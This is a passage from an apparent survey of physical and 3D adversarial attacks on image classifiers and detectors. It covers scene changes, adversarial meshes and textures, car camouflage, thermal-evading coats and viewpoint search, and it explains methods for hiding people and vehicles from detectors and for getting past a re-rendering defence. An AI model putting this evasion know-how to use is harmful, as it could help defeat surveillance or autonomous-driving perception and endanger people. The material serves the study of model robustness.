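A scene attack could not have beaten a perfect pixel attack in this comparison, because a pixel attacker can directly write any image that a scene change produces within the pixel limit. The experiment could only measure the size of the gap between them.

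Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, varied the number of parameters directly. They altered photographs of faces using a generative network with adjustable settings for attributes such as glasses or age. The network acts as the renderer, although its settings describe a picture more loosely than scene parameters do. Their target was a gender classifier with 99.7% accuracy, which they attacked on 500 images. Accuracy fell to 52% when they changed only glasses, 35% when they changed only age, and 14% when they changed only the shape of the nose. Changing three attributes together reduced it to between 1% and 3%.

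Letting an attack change more attributes did not always make it stronger. When Joshi and colleagues chained three single-attribute networks for glasses, age and nose shape, accuracy fell only to 18%, a weaker result than changing the nose alone. With another generator and five attributes, their optimiser left accuracy at 70.4%, while taking the worst of ten random settings lowered it to 32.8%, so the optimiser had missed harmful settings.

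The study also limited pixel attacks to the largest pixel change in its multi-attribute attacks. The strongest pixel attack reduced accuracy to zero, and the best attribute attack reduced it to 1%. Two other pixel attacks were weaker. The fast gradient sign method left accuracy at 91.6%, and an iterative version left it at 26.2%. Every image from the attribute attacks was within the pixel limit, so the pixel attacks could have produced the same images. Their two poor results must therefore come from their search methods, not from any advantage of attributes over pixels.

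For a linear classifier, Joshi and colleagues prove an upper bound on the damage. Let two classes form round clouds of points with spread $\sigma$, let $a$ measure how far the classifier separates their centres, and let the attacker combine $k$ fixed patterns with a limit of $\epsilon$ per pixel. The share $\beta$ of inputs that the attacker can turn into errors satisfies

$$\beta \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{(a-kc\epsilon)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

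as long as $a \ge kc\epsilon$, where $c$ depends on how well the patterns line up with the classifier's weights. With $a=3$, $\sigma=1$ and $c\epsilon=0.5$, the bound is 4.4% for one pattern and 61% for four. This is a ceiling, so it allows for stronger attacks as $k$ grows but doesn't guarantee them.

An attacker who prints a flat image already loses some independent control over its pixels. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, even the noise that survived printing raised the model's loss far less than the same kind of attack did on digital files. The paper suggests that this is because pixels in the photograph do not line up exactly with those in the file, and because physical distortions narrow the range of values the attacker can produce.

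Pixel noise is powerful because each pixel can be changed independently, but that independence also makes the noise very unlikely to arise by accident. *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018) argues that, among all possible arrangements of light, traffic and weather, a camera has an infinitesimal chance of recording such uncorrelated values. A harmful pose or lamp position is harder to find on purpose but could occur without an attacker.

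### Re-rendering as a defence

Zeng and colleagues also tried to translate pixel attacks into scene changes. They took a clean render $Y$ with adversarial noise $\Delta Y$ and searched for scene parameters that would produce the same picture, by minimising

$$\|Y+\Delta Y-r(X+\Delta X)\|_1$$

Researchers tried two optimisers with three step sizes each, but for AlexNet the difference hardly fell. Only 8 of the re-rendered images kept the wrong label, and AlexNet classified the vast majority correctly. The researchers infer that estimating the scene behind an incoming image, rendering it again, and classifying the new render could defend against such attacks.

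The attacker in this test knew nothing of the defence, and optimised the noise to fool AlexNet on the edited file, not to survive re-rendering. An informed attacker would include the defence in the search and minimise $L\big(f(r(\hat X(Y+\Delta Y)))\big)$, where $\hat X$ is the defender's estimate of the scene. The estimate may have no useful gradient, but this gives little protection. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner got past most defences of the time by approximating gradients.

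An attacker could get round the defence even more simply by running the surface-normal attack, saving the resulting render and inserting that file into the data stream. Because the file is already a render, a defence that fits it perfectly would also reproduce the error it causes. In the experiment, such renders fooled AlexNet in 89.27% of cases. A defender could keep the normals fixed, but would then have to know the shape of every object in advance.

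The test also favoured the defence. Zeng and colleagues start their attack searches from the true scene parameters and describe the defence's search as barely changed, so it probably starts there too. If the fit hardly moves from that point, its output is almost the original clean render, and AlexNet had classified all of those correctly. A car's camera supplies only the image, so a real defender would have to estimate shape, material and light from scratch. Mistakes in that estimate would cause errors on ordinary images, which Zeng and colleagues did not measure. Their result supports the claim that ordinary pixel noise is hard to imitate with a scene, but it is much weaker evidence for a working defence. Re-rendering would not help at all against a repainted car, because an accurate estimate of the scene would include the paint.

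### Measuring the size of a scene change

Zeng and colleagues measured pixel changes because scene parameters have no common unit. A lamp's brightness and an object's rotation are on different scales, and a position has no natural maximum. Their $p$ puts every attack on one scale, but it can exaggerate harmless changes. If a picture consists of vertical black and white stripes one pixel wide, moving it sideways by one pixel changes every value by the full range, yet a person would hardly notice. People can also recognise objects despite large changes that they do notice. *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images* (2017) inverts the brightness of pictures, which changes pixel values greatly, and points out that a person would still recognise the objects while networks often fail.

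Liu and colleagues propose limiting changes to the scene's parameters instead. Their "parametric norm-ball" contains all scenes whose parameters lie within a set distance of the original's. In one test, they allowed each lighting coefficient to change by 0.1 and each surface point to move by 0.002 along each axis. They also compared a pixel attack with changes to lighting and shape that produced the same largest pixel change, about 0.82. The pixel attack produced unrealistic images, while the lighting and shape changes still gave natural-looking renders. A pixel limit strict enough to exclude the unrealistic images would therefore exclude the natural-looking ones too.

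Limits on different scene parameters are hard to compare because there is no common scale for changing a lighting coefficient by 0.1 and moving a vertex by 0.002. The effect of a limit also depends on how the scene is described. Liu and colleagues divided their meshes into more than 10,000 vertices to give the attack more freedom, so the same 0.002 limit allowed finer dents than it would on a coarse mesh.

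Dividing each change by the parameter's range removes the units, if the range is known. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) did this in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution* for classifiers they had trained on about half a million renders. They started from correctly classified images and used an evolutionary search to look for errors nearby. For the network ResNet18, moving the camera produced an error in 71% of cases, with an average change of 1.83% of the range, and changing the light did so in 42% of cases, with an average change of 6.52%. For a vision transformer (ViT), a newer type of network, the rates were 85% for the camera and 65% for the light.

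These rates are higher than in the Blender experiments, where scene attacks rarely succeeded, because the two experiments set different tasks. Madan and colleagues put no limit on the pixel difference, and a slight camera movement shifts an object's outline across many pixels. They attacked correctly classified images without selecting the ones the networks were most confident about. Their networks were also less accurate before any attack. On new renders of familiar objects, ResNet18 was right 75% of the time and the transformer 58%, so a small change was more likely to cause an error. Scene attacks can therefore be easier when the limit is on camera movement than when it is on pixels.

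Neither measure shows whether a person would still recognise the object, which the definition of an adversarial example requires. Asking people about every image is slow, so researchers use models instead. Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AdvDreamer Unveils*, trained a model to score how realistic and physically plausible an image looks. The language model GPT-4o scored the 120,000 training examples, and volunteers checked and corrected the scores. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, used GPT-4o itself to rate realism on a four-point scale. Ordinary photographs scored 3.65, randomly relit ones 2.56 and adversarially relit ones 2.11, so some of the attack's strength came from making the images less realistic.

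An altered scene can look unrealistic and still be recognisable. The flipped-over school bus in *Strike (with) a Pose* looks odd, but a person can still tell that it is a bus. A realistic alteration, however, may change the correct answer, as when an attack on a question about an object's colour repaints the object. The most reliable way to check whether the answer has changed is to have people answer the same question about the altered scene.

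### Newer models

AlexNet dates from 2012 and ResNet-34 from 2015, so the gap may be larger or smaller on current models. Recent attacks show that changing a few scene parameters can still greatly reduce models' performance. *When Lighting Deceives* relit 300 photographs with three simulated lamps, each described by four numbers, and tested versions of CLIP, a model that matches images to text. The accuracy of the smallest version fell from 97% to 46%, and that of a much larger one from 98% to 84%. Random lighting reduced the smallest version's accuracy to 71%. The attack worked best with two lamps, which again suggests that extra parameters can make the search harder. Ruan and colleagues used six numbers to vary an object's rotation, position and size. They report drops of 65% to 80% for the vision-language models OpenCLIP and BLIP-2 in recognition tasks, and of nearly 50% for GPT-4o in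 captioning and question answering.

These figures cannot be compared with the 14.16% for illumination on ResNet-34, because the newer attacks penalise unnatural images and have no strict limit on pixel changes. *When Lighting Deceives* compares its attack with random lighting and two earlier lighting attacks, but not with a pixel attack of the same size. Both newer attacks also alter the photographs with generative models, which can introduce flaws of their own. Ruan and colleagues added their realism score partly to make sure that the new pose, and not a badly generated image, caused the errors. No matched test of pixel and scene attacks on current vision-language models seems to exist yet.

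Altering an object's surface gives attackers more local control than changing the lighting or pose. *Tex3D* (2026) attacks vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. It optimises the object's whole texture map without changing its shape.

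## Adversarial meshes and surface textures

An attacker who can modify an object directly can move the vertices of its mesh or change its surface colours. Xiao and colleagues tried both on the same objects with MeshAdv, an attack they posted in 2018.

### Moving the vertices

Xiao and colleagues used uniformly coloured models of seven kinds of object, so the classifiers under attack, DenseNet and Inception-v3, could rely only on outline and shading. For each kind of object, they chose 72 combinations of camera and lamp that gave images both classifiers labelled correctly. They then tried to make each classifier mistake every image for each of the other six classes, a total of 3,024 targeted attacks per classifier.

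The search minimises a sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{perceptual}}$$

The adversarial loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is a cross-entropy. With $p_k$ for the probability that the classifier gives to class $k$, and $t$ for the target class, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = -\log p_t - \sum_{k\neq t}\log(1-p_k)$$

The loss falls as the target class gains probability and the other classes lose it. The published formula omits the minus signs needed for the search to minimise this loss. Against the detector YOLOv3, the researchers instead minimised the highest probability of the chosen label in any box, so that the object would disappear from the output.

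The second term keeps the object looking normal. For changes of shape, it is a Laplacian penalty on the displacement $\Delta\mathbf{v}_i$ of each vertex from its original position:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{perceptual}} = \sum_i \sum_{q\in\mathcal{N}(i)} \|\Delta\mathbf{v}_i - \Delta\mathbf{v}_q\|^2$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(i)$ is the set of vertices that share an edge with vertex $i$. If two neighbours both move 1 mm in the same direction, their pair adds nothing. If they move 1 mm in opposite directions, the difference is 2 mm, and its square, 4, is counted once for each vertex, so the pair adds 8. The penalty is therefore higher for spikes than for a gentle swelling. It depends only on how differently neighbours move, so shifting the whole object adds no penalty. Without such a penalty, vertices that move independently can tangle the mesh.

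For each attack, the researchers ran 1,000 rounds of Adam, a standard gradient method that adapts the step size for each parameter. They did this five times, using a binary search to set $\lambda$. Such a search usually increases the penalty after a successful run and reduces it after a failed one.

With the camera and lamp fixed, the attack succeeded in 98.6% to 100% of cases for both shape and texture. The 98.6% figures come from the target classes that were hardest to reach. All of these attacks are simulated and assume that the attacker knows exactly where the camera and lamp will be.

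Xiao and colleagues also checked whether people could still recognise the objects. On a crowd-work site, 49 participants saw each image for two seconds, then chose between the true class and the attacker's target. They chose the true class in 99.29% of 3,820 answers. The objects therefore still met the definition of an adversarial example, although choosing between an aeroplane and a bicycle is easier than naming an object unaided. The participants never compared an altered object with the original, so the study doesn't show whether anyone would notice the dents.

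### Why sharp curves are weak points

The search moved some parts of each mesh much further than others. In heat maps of the altered objects, Xiao and colleagues saw the largest movements near the camera and where the surface curves sharply, such as at edges. They explain that moving a vertex there turns the surrounding normals by a large angle, which changes the shading.

The angle of the light probably contributes too, because a matt surface's brightness varies with the cosine of its angle from facing the lamp, and a cosine hardly changes near zero. Tilting a panel by 5 degrees dims it by 0.4% if it squarely faces the lamp, but by about 15% if it is already turned 60 degrees away. The triangles of a flat panel all lie at one angle to a distant lamp, while those around a curved edge lie at many, so a small tilt is likely to have a large effect on some of them.

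### Wider views and another renderer

Xiao and colleagues also optimised shapes for 5, 10 or 15 camera directions at once, then tested them from 20 new directions in the same range. The table gives the targeted success rate.

| Directions in the search | 15-degree range | 35-degree range | 60-degree range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 45% | 28% |
| 10 | 73% | 58% | 38% |
| 15 | 79% | 74% | 48% |

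More directions helped in every range, but even the widest range covers only a sixth of a full turn around the object.

All these images came from the Neural Mesh Renderer, which leaves out shadows and light that bounces between surfaces. Xiao and colleagues rendered the finished shapes again, with the same camera and lamp, in Mitsuba, a slower program that simulates both effects. DenseNet misclassified 59.8% of the new images and Inception-v3 misclassified 60.9%, but the predicted class was rarely the attack's target. Inception-v3's error rate ranged from 32.1% for shapes aimed at "chair" to 83.3% for "bicycle". Some of the errors may come from the change of renderer rather than the attack, because the researchers had tested the unaltered objects only in the Neural Mesh Renderer.

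A targeted attack carried over to a scene rendered in Mitsuba when Xiao and colleagues treated the scene's camera and lighting as unknown and estimated them. They estimated the camera from the object's outline and fitted five lamps and a background light to its shading, then varied both estimates slightly while searching for the adversarial mesh. The classifier labelled an airliner in the Mitsuba image as a hammerhead shark, as intended. In another scene, an altered model of a rabbit made a detector miss a nearby chair. These are single examples, and the researchers did not make physical versions of any of their meshes.

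### Fitting a flat pattern to a curved surface

A texture is a flat image, so the renderer needs a way to match each point on the object's surface to a point in the image. This is usually a UV map, which gives every vertex two image coordinates, $u$ and $v$, between 0 and 1. The renderer interpolates these coordinates inside each triangle. If the corners have the coordinates (0.2, 0.2), (0.5, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.5), the centre takes its colour from the image at (0.3, 0.3).

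An artist or a program makes the map between the surface and the texture image by cutting the surface along seams and flattening the pieces. Most curved pieces cannot lie flat without stretching, so equal areas of the image may cover unequal areas of the object. The attacker backpropagates gradients from the render to the texture through the same map.

Wang and colleagues designed an attack with letter-shaped logos. They cut the logo's triangles out of each human model, flattened them and fixed the mapping from the flat logo to each body once. This let them optimise one flat logo on several bodies together. On a body left out of the optimisation, the logo hid the person from the detector in 40% of images on average. A patch optimised only as a flat image failed even when viewed from the front, because wrapping it round the clothes distorted it.

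Some attacks map the pattern onto the surface in other ways. CAMOU, an early vehicle camouflage, repeats one small pattern until it covers the car. *ACTIVE* (2023) uses tri-planar mapping, which projects a pattern along three perpendicular axes and blends the projections according to the direction the surface faces. This needs no hand-made seams, so the same pattern fits complicated bodywork and other car models.

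### Smoothness and printability

Left alone, the search tends to produce fine speckle, which a distant camera cannot resolve. Most texture attacks therefore add a smoothness penalty. Hull and colleagues give the common form, called total variation, for a texture $x$:

$$TV(x)=\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{(x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2+(x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2}$$

Each texture pixel is penalised for differing from the pixels beside it and below it. Some attacks leave the square root out of this penalty, which changes the patterns it favours. Along one row of pixels, a sudden jump from black to white adds 1 to the penalty in both versions. A fade in ten equal steps also adds 1 with the root, but only 0.1 without it. The version without the root therefore favours soft fades over sharp edges, while both versions penalise speckle.

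Smoothness makes the attack stronger as well as tidier. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, removed the penalty from their search for a car camouflage. In simulation, the success rate against convolutional detectors that they had not used in the search fell from 82.08% to 67.90%. (Convolutional networks, or CNNs, scan an image with small filters.)

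The penalty can also erase useful patterns. When the camera is on the left of the car, the right side gets no gradient from the detector, but the penalty keeps smoothing it. Liu and colleagues therefore update only the parts in view. Without this restriction, the success rate by the same measure was 73.56%.

Printers cannot reproduce every colour that a screen can show. The non-printability score, which Hull and colleagues also describe, compares a colour $\hat p$ with a set $P$ of colours that the printer can make:

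$$NPS(\hat p)=\prod_{p\in P}|\hat p-p|$$

The score is the product of a colour's distances from each printable colour, so it is zero if the colour matches any one of them. For a printer with only two greys, 0.1 and 0.9, a mid-grey of 0.5 scores $0.4\times0.4=0.16$, while 0.85 scores $0.75\times0.05=0.0375$, so the penalty pulls colours towards the nearest printable colour. The attacker can compare scores only within one palette, because a larger palette adds more factors below 1, which shrink the product whether or not the colour is printable.

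### From a turtle to cars and clothes

Athalye and colleagues accounted for printing errors by varying the colours during the search. The classifier recognised unaltered prints of their turtle and baseball in every photograph, so the new textures caused the wrong answers. When the classifier did not give an altered print its target label, it usually gave another wrong one. This happened in 16 of 100 photographs of the turtle and 31 of 100 of the baseball. The classifier recognised the altered baseball in only 10 photographs.

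In simulation, the success rate varied across textures with a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points, and a long tail of textures did much worse than the average. The classifier correctly named only 68.8% of the unaltered renders, compared with 1.1% of the altered ones.

Hiding a car from a detector requires a different loss. In *FCA*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2021) camouflaged a whole car except for its glass, tyres and lights. They rendered the car into pictures from the driving simulator CARLA and attacked YOLOv3 using a loss with three terms: the overlap between the predicted box and the true one, the detector's confidence that the box holds an object, and the probability of "car". They then tested the camouflage on four other detectors, using 3,000 simulated images. The table shows the share of cars each detector found. DAS is an earlier camouflage that covers the roof, bonnet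 and doors and mainly targets classifiers.

| Camouflage | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.07% | 86.04% | 81.54% | 89.24% |
| DAS | 72.58% | 62.11% | 68.81% | 70.21% |
| DAS, full coverage | 60.52% | 51.43% | 49.93% | 52.07% |
| FCA | 32.07% | 34.00% | 28.67% | 30.80% |

Covering more of the car explains only part of FCA's lead over DAS. On YOLOv5, extending DAS to the whole car lowered the detection rate by 12 points, and FCA lowered it by another 28. That further drop probably comes from attacking the detector's own outputs.

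FCA pastes a simply lit car into a realistic street, and later attacks tried to make the car look as realistic as the street. *DTA* (2022) trains a network to learn how a photo-realistic simulator changes the colours of a car's surface, then applies the same changes to each candidate pattern. *RAUCA* (2024) adds a network that extracts light and weather from the scene and applies them to the painted car. Its extended version, *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (2024), replaces 128 fixed viewpoints with a broader range and matches the simulated paint to the material used on the researchers' physical model.

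Adversarial textures still fail from some viewpoints despite better rendering. *ALLUDE* (2026) re-tested CAMOU, FCA and RAUCA on a simulated car alongside a new texture optimised against the detector DETR. The new texture hid the car completely in nine kinds of weather along one frontal camera path, but no texture hid it in every view from a moving camera.

Adversarial patterns on clothing also become less effective at some viewing angles, and they deform when the fabric bends. Wang and colleagues used an H-shaped logo to hide simulated people from YOLOv2 in 88% of images within 10 degrees of the front, compared with 1% without a logo. The rate fell towards zero as the body turned further, and the attack failed at 50 degrees because much of the logo was out of sight. SSD and Faster R-CNN, which they had not attacked, missed the person in 42% and 46% of images, respectively, across a range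 of 50 degrees either way. Without these detectors' miss rates for people with no logo, it is unclear how many of those misses the logo caused.

*VFACamou* (2026) optimises a texture for the whole garment over many poses. It reports better results than earlier clothing attacks, both on the detectors used during optimisation (Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8) and on others. These tests are also simulated.

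### Shape compared with texture

Xiao and colleagues argue that a pattern on a plain object attracts attention, while a slight change of shape may not. But the texture changes in their own tests were also small, averaging about three brightness levels out of 255. Patterns become conspicuous when they have to work from many angles. FCA starts from random noise and doesn't limit how much the colours can change. *ACTIVE* produces a pattern closer to graffiti, though its discussion of limitations still calls the result abstract. *ACTIVE* also points out that people can legally paint their cars, so a conspicuous pattern may not hinder the attacker much.

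An adversarial texture is easier to manufacture than an adversarial shape. An attacker can print the texture on film and stick it to an existing object, although Hull and colleagues note that covering a large surface is expensive and that some attackers cover only a small area, such as a door. Changing the shape requires making a new object. Its mesh must form a closed surface that doesn't pass through itself, and the printer must reproduce shallow dents accurately. Some researchers print shape and texture together. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes CAC, an attack for which researchers 3D-printed a complete model vehicle with its camouflage and tested it from all sides.

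Texture has also held up better when the view changes. The classifier gave the turtle the attacker's chosen label in 82% of photographs taken from many directions, while MeshAdv's shapes had a 48% success rate in simulation over a 60-degree range of views. The comparison is rough because the attacks used different objects and allowed different amounts of change. Still, the result fits how they work, since paint keeps its colour from every side, while a dent's shading depends on the lighting and its outline depends on the camera position.

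There is little evidence on whether adversarial shapes transfer between models. MeshAdv measured transfer between renderers but not between networks. Papers on texture attacks have often measured transfer between networks, and most of the recent progress has been on textures.

### Transfer across detectors

A camouflage optimised against one detector tends to exploit that detector's peculiarities. Liu and colleagues tried to avoid this by attacking four at once. To choose them, they computed the gradient of the loss for each candidate detector on the same images, and measured how far two gradients $g_a$ and $g_b$ agree:

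$$S=\frac{\langle g_a,g_b\rangle}{\|g_a\|\,\|g_b\|}$$

A value near 1 means that attacking the two detectors requires the same change of texture, and a value near -1 means that it requires opposite changes. The researchers began with the least similar pair and kept adding the detector that least resembled those already chosen. They chose YOLOv3, ConvNeXt, Swin-T and ViTDet, the last two of which are vision transformers. Two similar detectors, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, worked much less well together than two dissimilar ones, and adding a fifth detector helped very little.

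Gradients from dissimilar detectors often conflict, so adding them cancels much of the signal. If two gradients have length 1 and a cosine similarity of -0.8, their sum has a length of only 0.63. Liu and colleagues transform the gradients to be perpendicular, which shrinks the part that conflicts and stretches the part they share. The new sum has a length of 1.41, and following it lowers both losses. They do this separately for each block of 16 by 16 texture pixels, because two detectors' gradients may align on the roof and conflict on a door. Treating the whole texture as one block reduced the attack's success against unseen convolutional detectors from 82.08% to 70.95%.

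They also attack the detectors' internal signals. One loss term lowers the average activity in the area of the car and flattens its peaks, on the assumption that different detectors rely on similar internal features. Without this term, the same success rate fell to 68.75%.

The researchers optimised the pattern in 60 simulated places and tested it in 20 others, at distances of 5 to 40 metres. They counted an attack as successful when the detector's confidence in the car dropped below 50%. For a physical test, they printed the pattern on film and wrapped it round a 1:18 model car.

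| Detectors | Simulated | Model car |
|---|---|---|
| The four used in the search | 76.81% | 65.71% |
| Other convolutional networks | 82.08% | 72.76% |
| Other vision transformers | 79.99% | 70.63% |

The camouflage did better against unfamiliar detectors than against the four it was built on, the reverse of the usual pattern. This is probably because the selection of those four favoured unusual detectors, some of them hard to fool, so the two groups differ in difficulty as well as familiarity. The loss of about 10 points on the model car is moderate, but a small model in a test scene is very different from a full-sized car in traffic.

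The researchers also applied the pattern, which they had made for an SUV, to a sports car and a minibus by changing only the UV map. They show examples in which it still works but give no success rate. When they added a segmentation network, which labels every pixel, to the search, a single texture impaired both detection and segmentation. The average precision of the detector Swin-T fell from 93.78% to 46.59%. For the segmentation network KNet, the overlap between the predicted and true car areas fell from 83.80% to 37.91%.

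Camouflage made by editing pictures of cars can also transfer to other detectors. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports a drop of at least 47.1% in average precision on detectors that the attack had no access to. In a physical test, the researchers projected camouflaged images onto model vehicles fixed to a white board and photographed them with a phone, and the detector's confidence clearly fell. A projector colours only the side that faces it, so this test provides little evidence about a painted car seen from all sides.

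### Hiding from thermal cameras

A thermal camera records the heat that surfaces give off, so an attacker has to control temperature instead of colour. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) traces the methods from light bulbs and heating films to hot or cold patches that need no power. It notes that most of these methods suit a single person, pose or frame and often fail when the wearer moves.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, designed a coat to fool detectors from every side. They fixed 36 squares of aerogel, a strong insulator, to the inside of an ordinary sun-protection coat. Each square is 6 cm wide and shows up as a dark patch in a thermal image, while the coat looks normal to the eye. The search controls only the position and rotation of each square, for a total of 108 numbers. Its loss combines YOLOv9's confidence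 score for the person with a term that spreads the squares out to prevent overlap. To make the simulation realistic, they covered their 3D models with real thermal photographs of clothes, taken by day and by night, indoors and outdoors.

They then made the coat and filmed volunteers turning on the spot, 3 to 7 metres from the camera. The table gives the share of people that YOLOv9 missed in 6,000 images.

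| Clothing | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coat | 7.12% | 8.38% |
| Coat with randomly placed squares | 26.53% | 23.03% |
| Coat with optimised squares | 80.11% | 76.85% |

The random squares use the same amount of insulation, so the arrangement accounts for most of the effect. More insulation doesn't always help. In simulation, success rose from 22.38% with 6 squares to 86.38% with 36, then fell to 83.73% with 60. The rates also depend on the confidence threshold for a detection. The researchers set it at 0.7, so a person whom YOLOv9 found with a confidence of 0.65 counts as hidden. *VFACamou* sets it at 0.5, which makes success harder for the attacker.

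The coat's success rate fell only from 83.17% to 77.83% over five hours. When standing volunteers crossed their arms, they covered the squares on the chest, and the success rate fell from 81.06% to 60.79%. The rate also dropped quickly beyond 8 metres, a serious limit if the camera is on a car that has to spot people from much further away. In weather above 30°C, the squares come close to body temperature and the pattern fades.

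The coat optimised on YOLOv9 alone did much worse against other detectors. In the physical tests, it hid people from YOLOv8 in 50.11% of cases and from DINO in 18.55%. Zhu and colleagues then optimised a second coat on the summed losses of YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR, which raised the two rates to 68.33% and 57.29%. The sum worked without the gradient corrections that Liu and colleagues found necessary for cars, perhaps because 108 numbers leave less room to exploit the quirks of a single detector.

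Since the coat looks ordinary in visible light, a normal camera beside the thermal one could still detect the wearer. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) attacks detectors that combine images from both cameras. Its clothes carry visible and thermal patterns in areas that don't overlap. The researchers filmed groups of two to four volunteers with an iPhone and a thermal camera, and extracted 5,220 image pairs from 116 videos. For comparison, some volunteers wore ordinary clothes or random patterns, or held a patch from an earlier attack. The paper reports that the adversarial clothes evaded several detectors that merge the two images in different ways, across various scenes, angles and distances.

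## Pose, viewpoint, lighting and weather

An attacker can cause errors without changing an object's shape or paint, by tipping the object over, shining a lamp on it or choosing the camera's position. Such attacks have few parameters. Six numbers specify an object's position and rotation, however detailed its mesh is, so even a random search can explore much of the space. But vans can tip over and lamps can fail without an attacker, so it is less clear that errors in these conditions result from an attack.

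### Random poses of familiar objects

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, posted in 2018, Alcorn, Li and colleagues tested the classifier Inception-v3 on realistic 3D models of 30 objects. Twenty were vehicles, and the rest included traffic lights and park benches. They first tested ordinary views, with each object upright and turned in steps of 30 degrees at three distances. The classifier got 83.23% of these right, compared with 77.45% of ImageNet photographs.

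They then drew poses at random, with every value of the three rotation angles equally likely and the object's centre anywhere in the camera's view up to a maximum distance. For the median object, the classifier was right in only 3.09% of poses, hence the claim that networks misclassify 97% of the pose space. Better light didn't help much, as the median difference in accuracy between the best and worst of three light levels was 2.29 percentage points.

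The 97% misclassification rate depends heavily on the distances sampled. The random distances covered a range of 28 units, while the ordinary views were at 4, 6 and 8 units. If both tests used the same scale and lens, at least 71% of the random poses showed the object smaller than any ordinary view did. The correct answers came mostly from objects close to the camera. Alcorn and colleagues claim only that people can recognise many of the misclassified renders. A different mix of distances would probably still give a high rate, because the correct answers also clustered around a few rotation angles.

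To measure sensitivity, the researchers took 100 correctly classified poses of each object and changed one parameter at a time to 100 random values. The table gives medians.

| Parameter changed | Share of new values that caused an error | Smallest harmful change found |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2.0 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the image |
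| Yaw | 69% | 10.31 degrees |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.02 degrees |
| Roll | 81% | 9.17 degrees |

A turn of 8 degrees is small, but the starting poses came from the random search. Many were already odd, and the classifier may only just have recognised them. It may tolerate larger turns from an ordinary front view.

Other models also failed on many of the same poses. For each object, the researchers picked 1,350 poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with at least 90% confidence. AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of them and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%. However, AlexNet misclassifies 99.67% of random poses of these objects, so its 99.9% is almost no evidence of transfer. AlexNet gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in only 10.1% of its errors, and ResNet-50 did so in 27.7%.

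For the 13 objects that it could detect reliably in ordinary views, the detector YOLOv3 failed on 75.5% of the poses that had fooled Inception-v3, but on only about 19% of the poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly. The two models therefore tend to fail on the same poses. Results varied widely between objects, with YOLOv3 correctly detecting the school bus in 0.3% of the adversarial poses and the jeans, which count as a person, in 70%.

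Poses that cause misclassification also occur in real photographs. Alcorn and colleagues collected 150 photographs from the Internet that Inception-v3 had misclassified, and posed their 3D models to match. Inception-v3 also misclassified 98.3% of the renders that matched photographs unlike ordinary ImageNet pictures.

### A search for bad viewpoints

Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, searched for harmful camera positions instead of sampling them blindly. A single bad viewpoint is of limited use to an attacker, because nobody can place a real camera with perfect precision. ViewFool therefore looks for a whole distribution $p$ of bad viewpoints. With $v$ for the camera's three rotation angles and three shifts, $J$ for the classifier's loss and $y$ for the correct label, it solves

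$$\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p}\big[J(f(r(v)),y)\big]+\lambda H(p)$$

The first term favours viewpoints that cause errors. On its own, it would shrink the distribution to the single worst viewpoint, because an average cannot exceed the maximum. The entropy $H(p)$ is larger for a more spread-out distribution, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the entropy in the search.

The renderer is a NeRF, trained on 100 pictures of each object. Computing its gradients for one 400-by-400-pixel image would take more than 300 gigabytes of graphics memory, so Dong and colleagues instead draw 50 viewpoints from a distribution in each round and shift the distribution towards those with a high loss. Suppose the distribution is centred on 0 degrees, and viewpoints at +10 and -10 degrees have losses of 2 and 1. The average of the two offsets, each multiplied by its loss, is $(2\times10-1\times10)/2=+5$, so the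 centre moves towards +10. The attacker needs only the model's outputs, so the method also works on black-box models.

The simulated tests used 100 detailed 3D models of ImageNet objects. The limits on the camera's movement were meant to keep every object recognisable to people. The table gives the share of images each classifier got wrong.

| Viewpoints | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.28% | 20.72% |
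| Random, within the limits | 53.98% | 47.52% |
| Drawn from ViewFool's distribution | 88.79% | 82.14% |
| Centre of ViewFool's distribution | 98% | 92% |

The NeRF's small visual errors contributed a little to these rates. With pictures of the original objects instead of the NeRF's images, the central viewpoint fooled ResNet-50 in 91% of cases. Without the entropy term, the central viewpoint's success rate was 96% on the NeRF's images and dropped further on the originals, to 87%. The entropy term widened the typical spread in yaw from 4.6 to 21.6 degrees, which makes it harder for the search to rely on a flaw that the NeRF shows from one exact angle.

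Dong and colleagues also tested eight real objects. They photographed each one with a phone, ran the search on a NeRF of it, and filmed the object from around the viewpoint the search found. ResNet-50 misclassified 81% to 100% of the video frames for seven of the objects, including a pineapple, a school bus and a shoe. It never misclassified the eighth, an orange, which looks much the same from every side. (Inception-v3 was also far more accurate on balls in random poses.) The test did not compare these viewpoints with randomly chosen ones, so it shows that bad viewpoints exist for real objects but not how much the search contributed.

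ImageNet-V is a test set of 10,000 images made using the viewpoints that worked against ResNet-50. Most of the 40 classifiers tested were right on 70% to 80% of ordinary views, but the best score on ImageNet-V was 49.85%, from a very large vision transformer. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones of the same design.

### Light as a short list of coefficients

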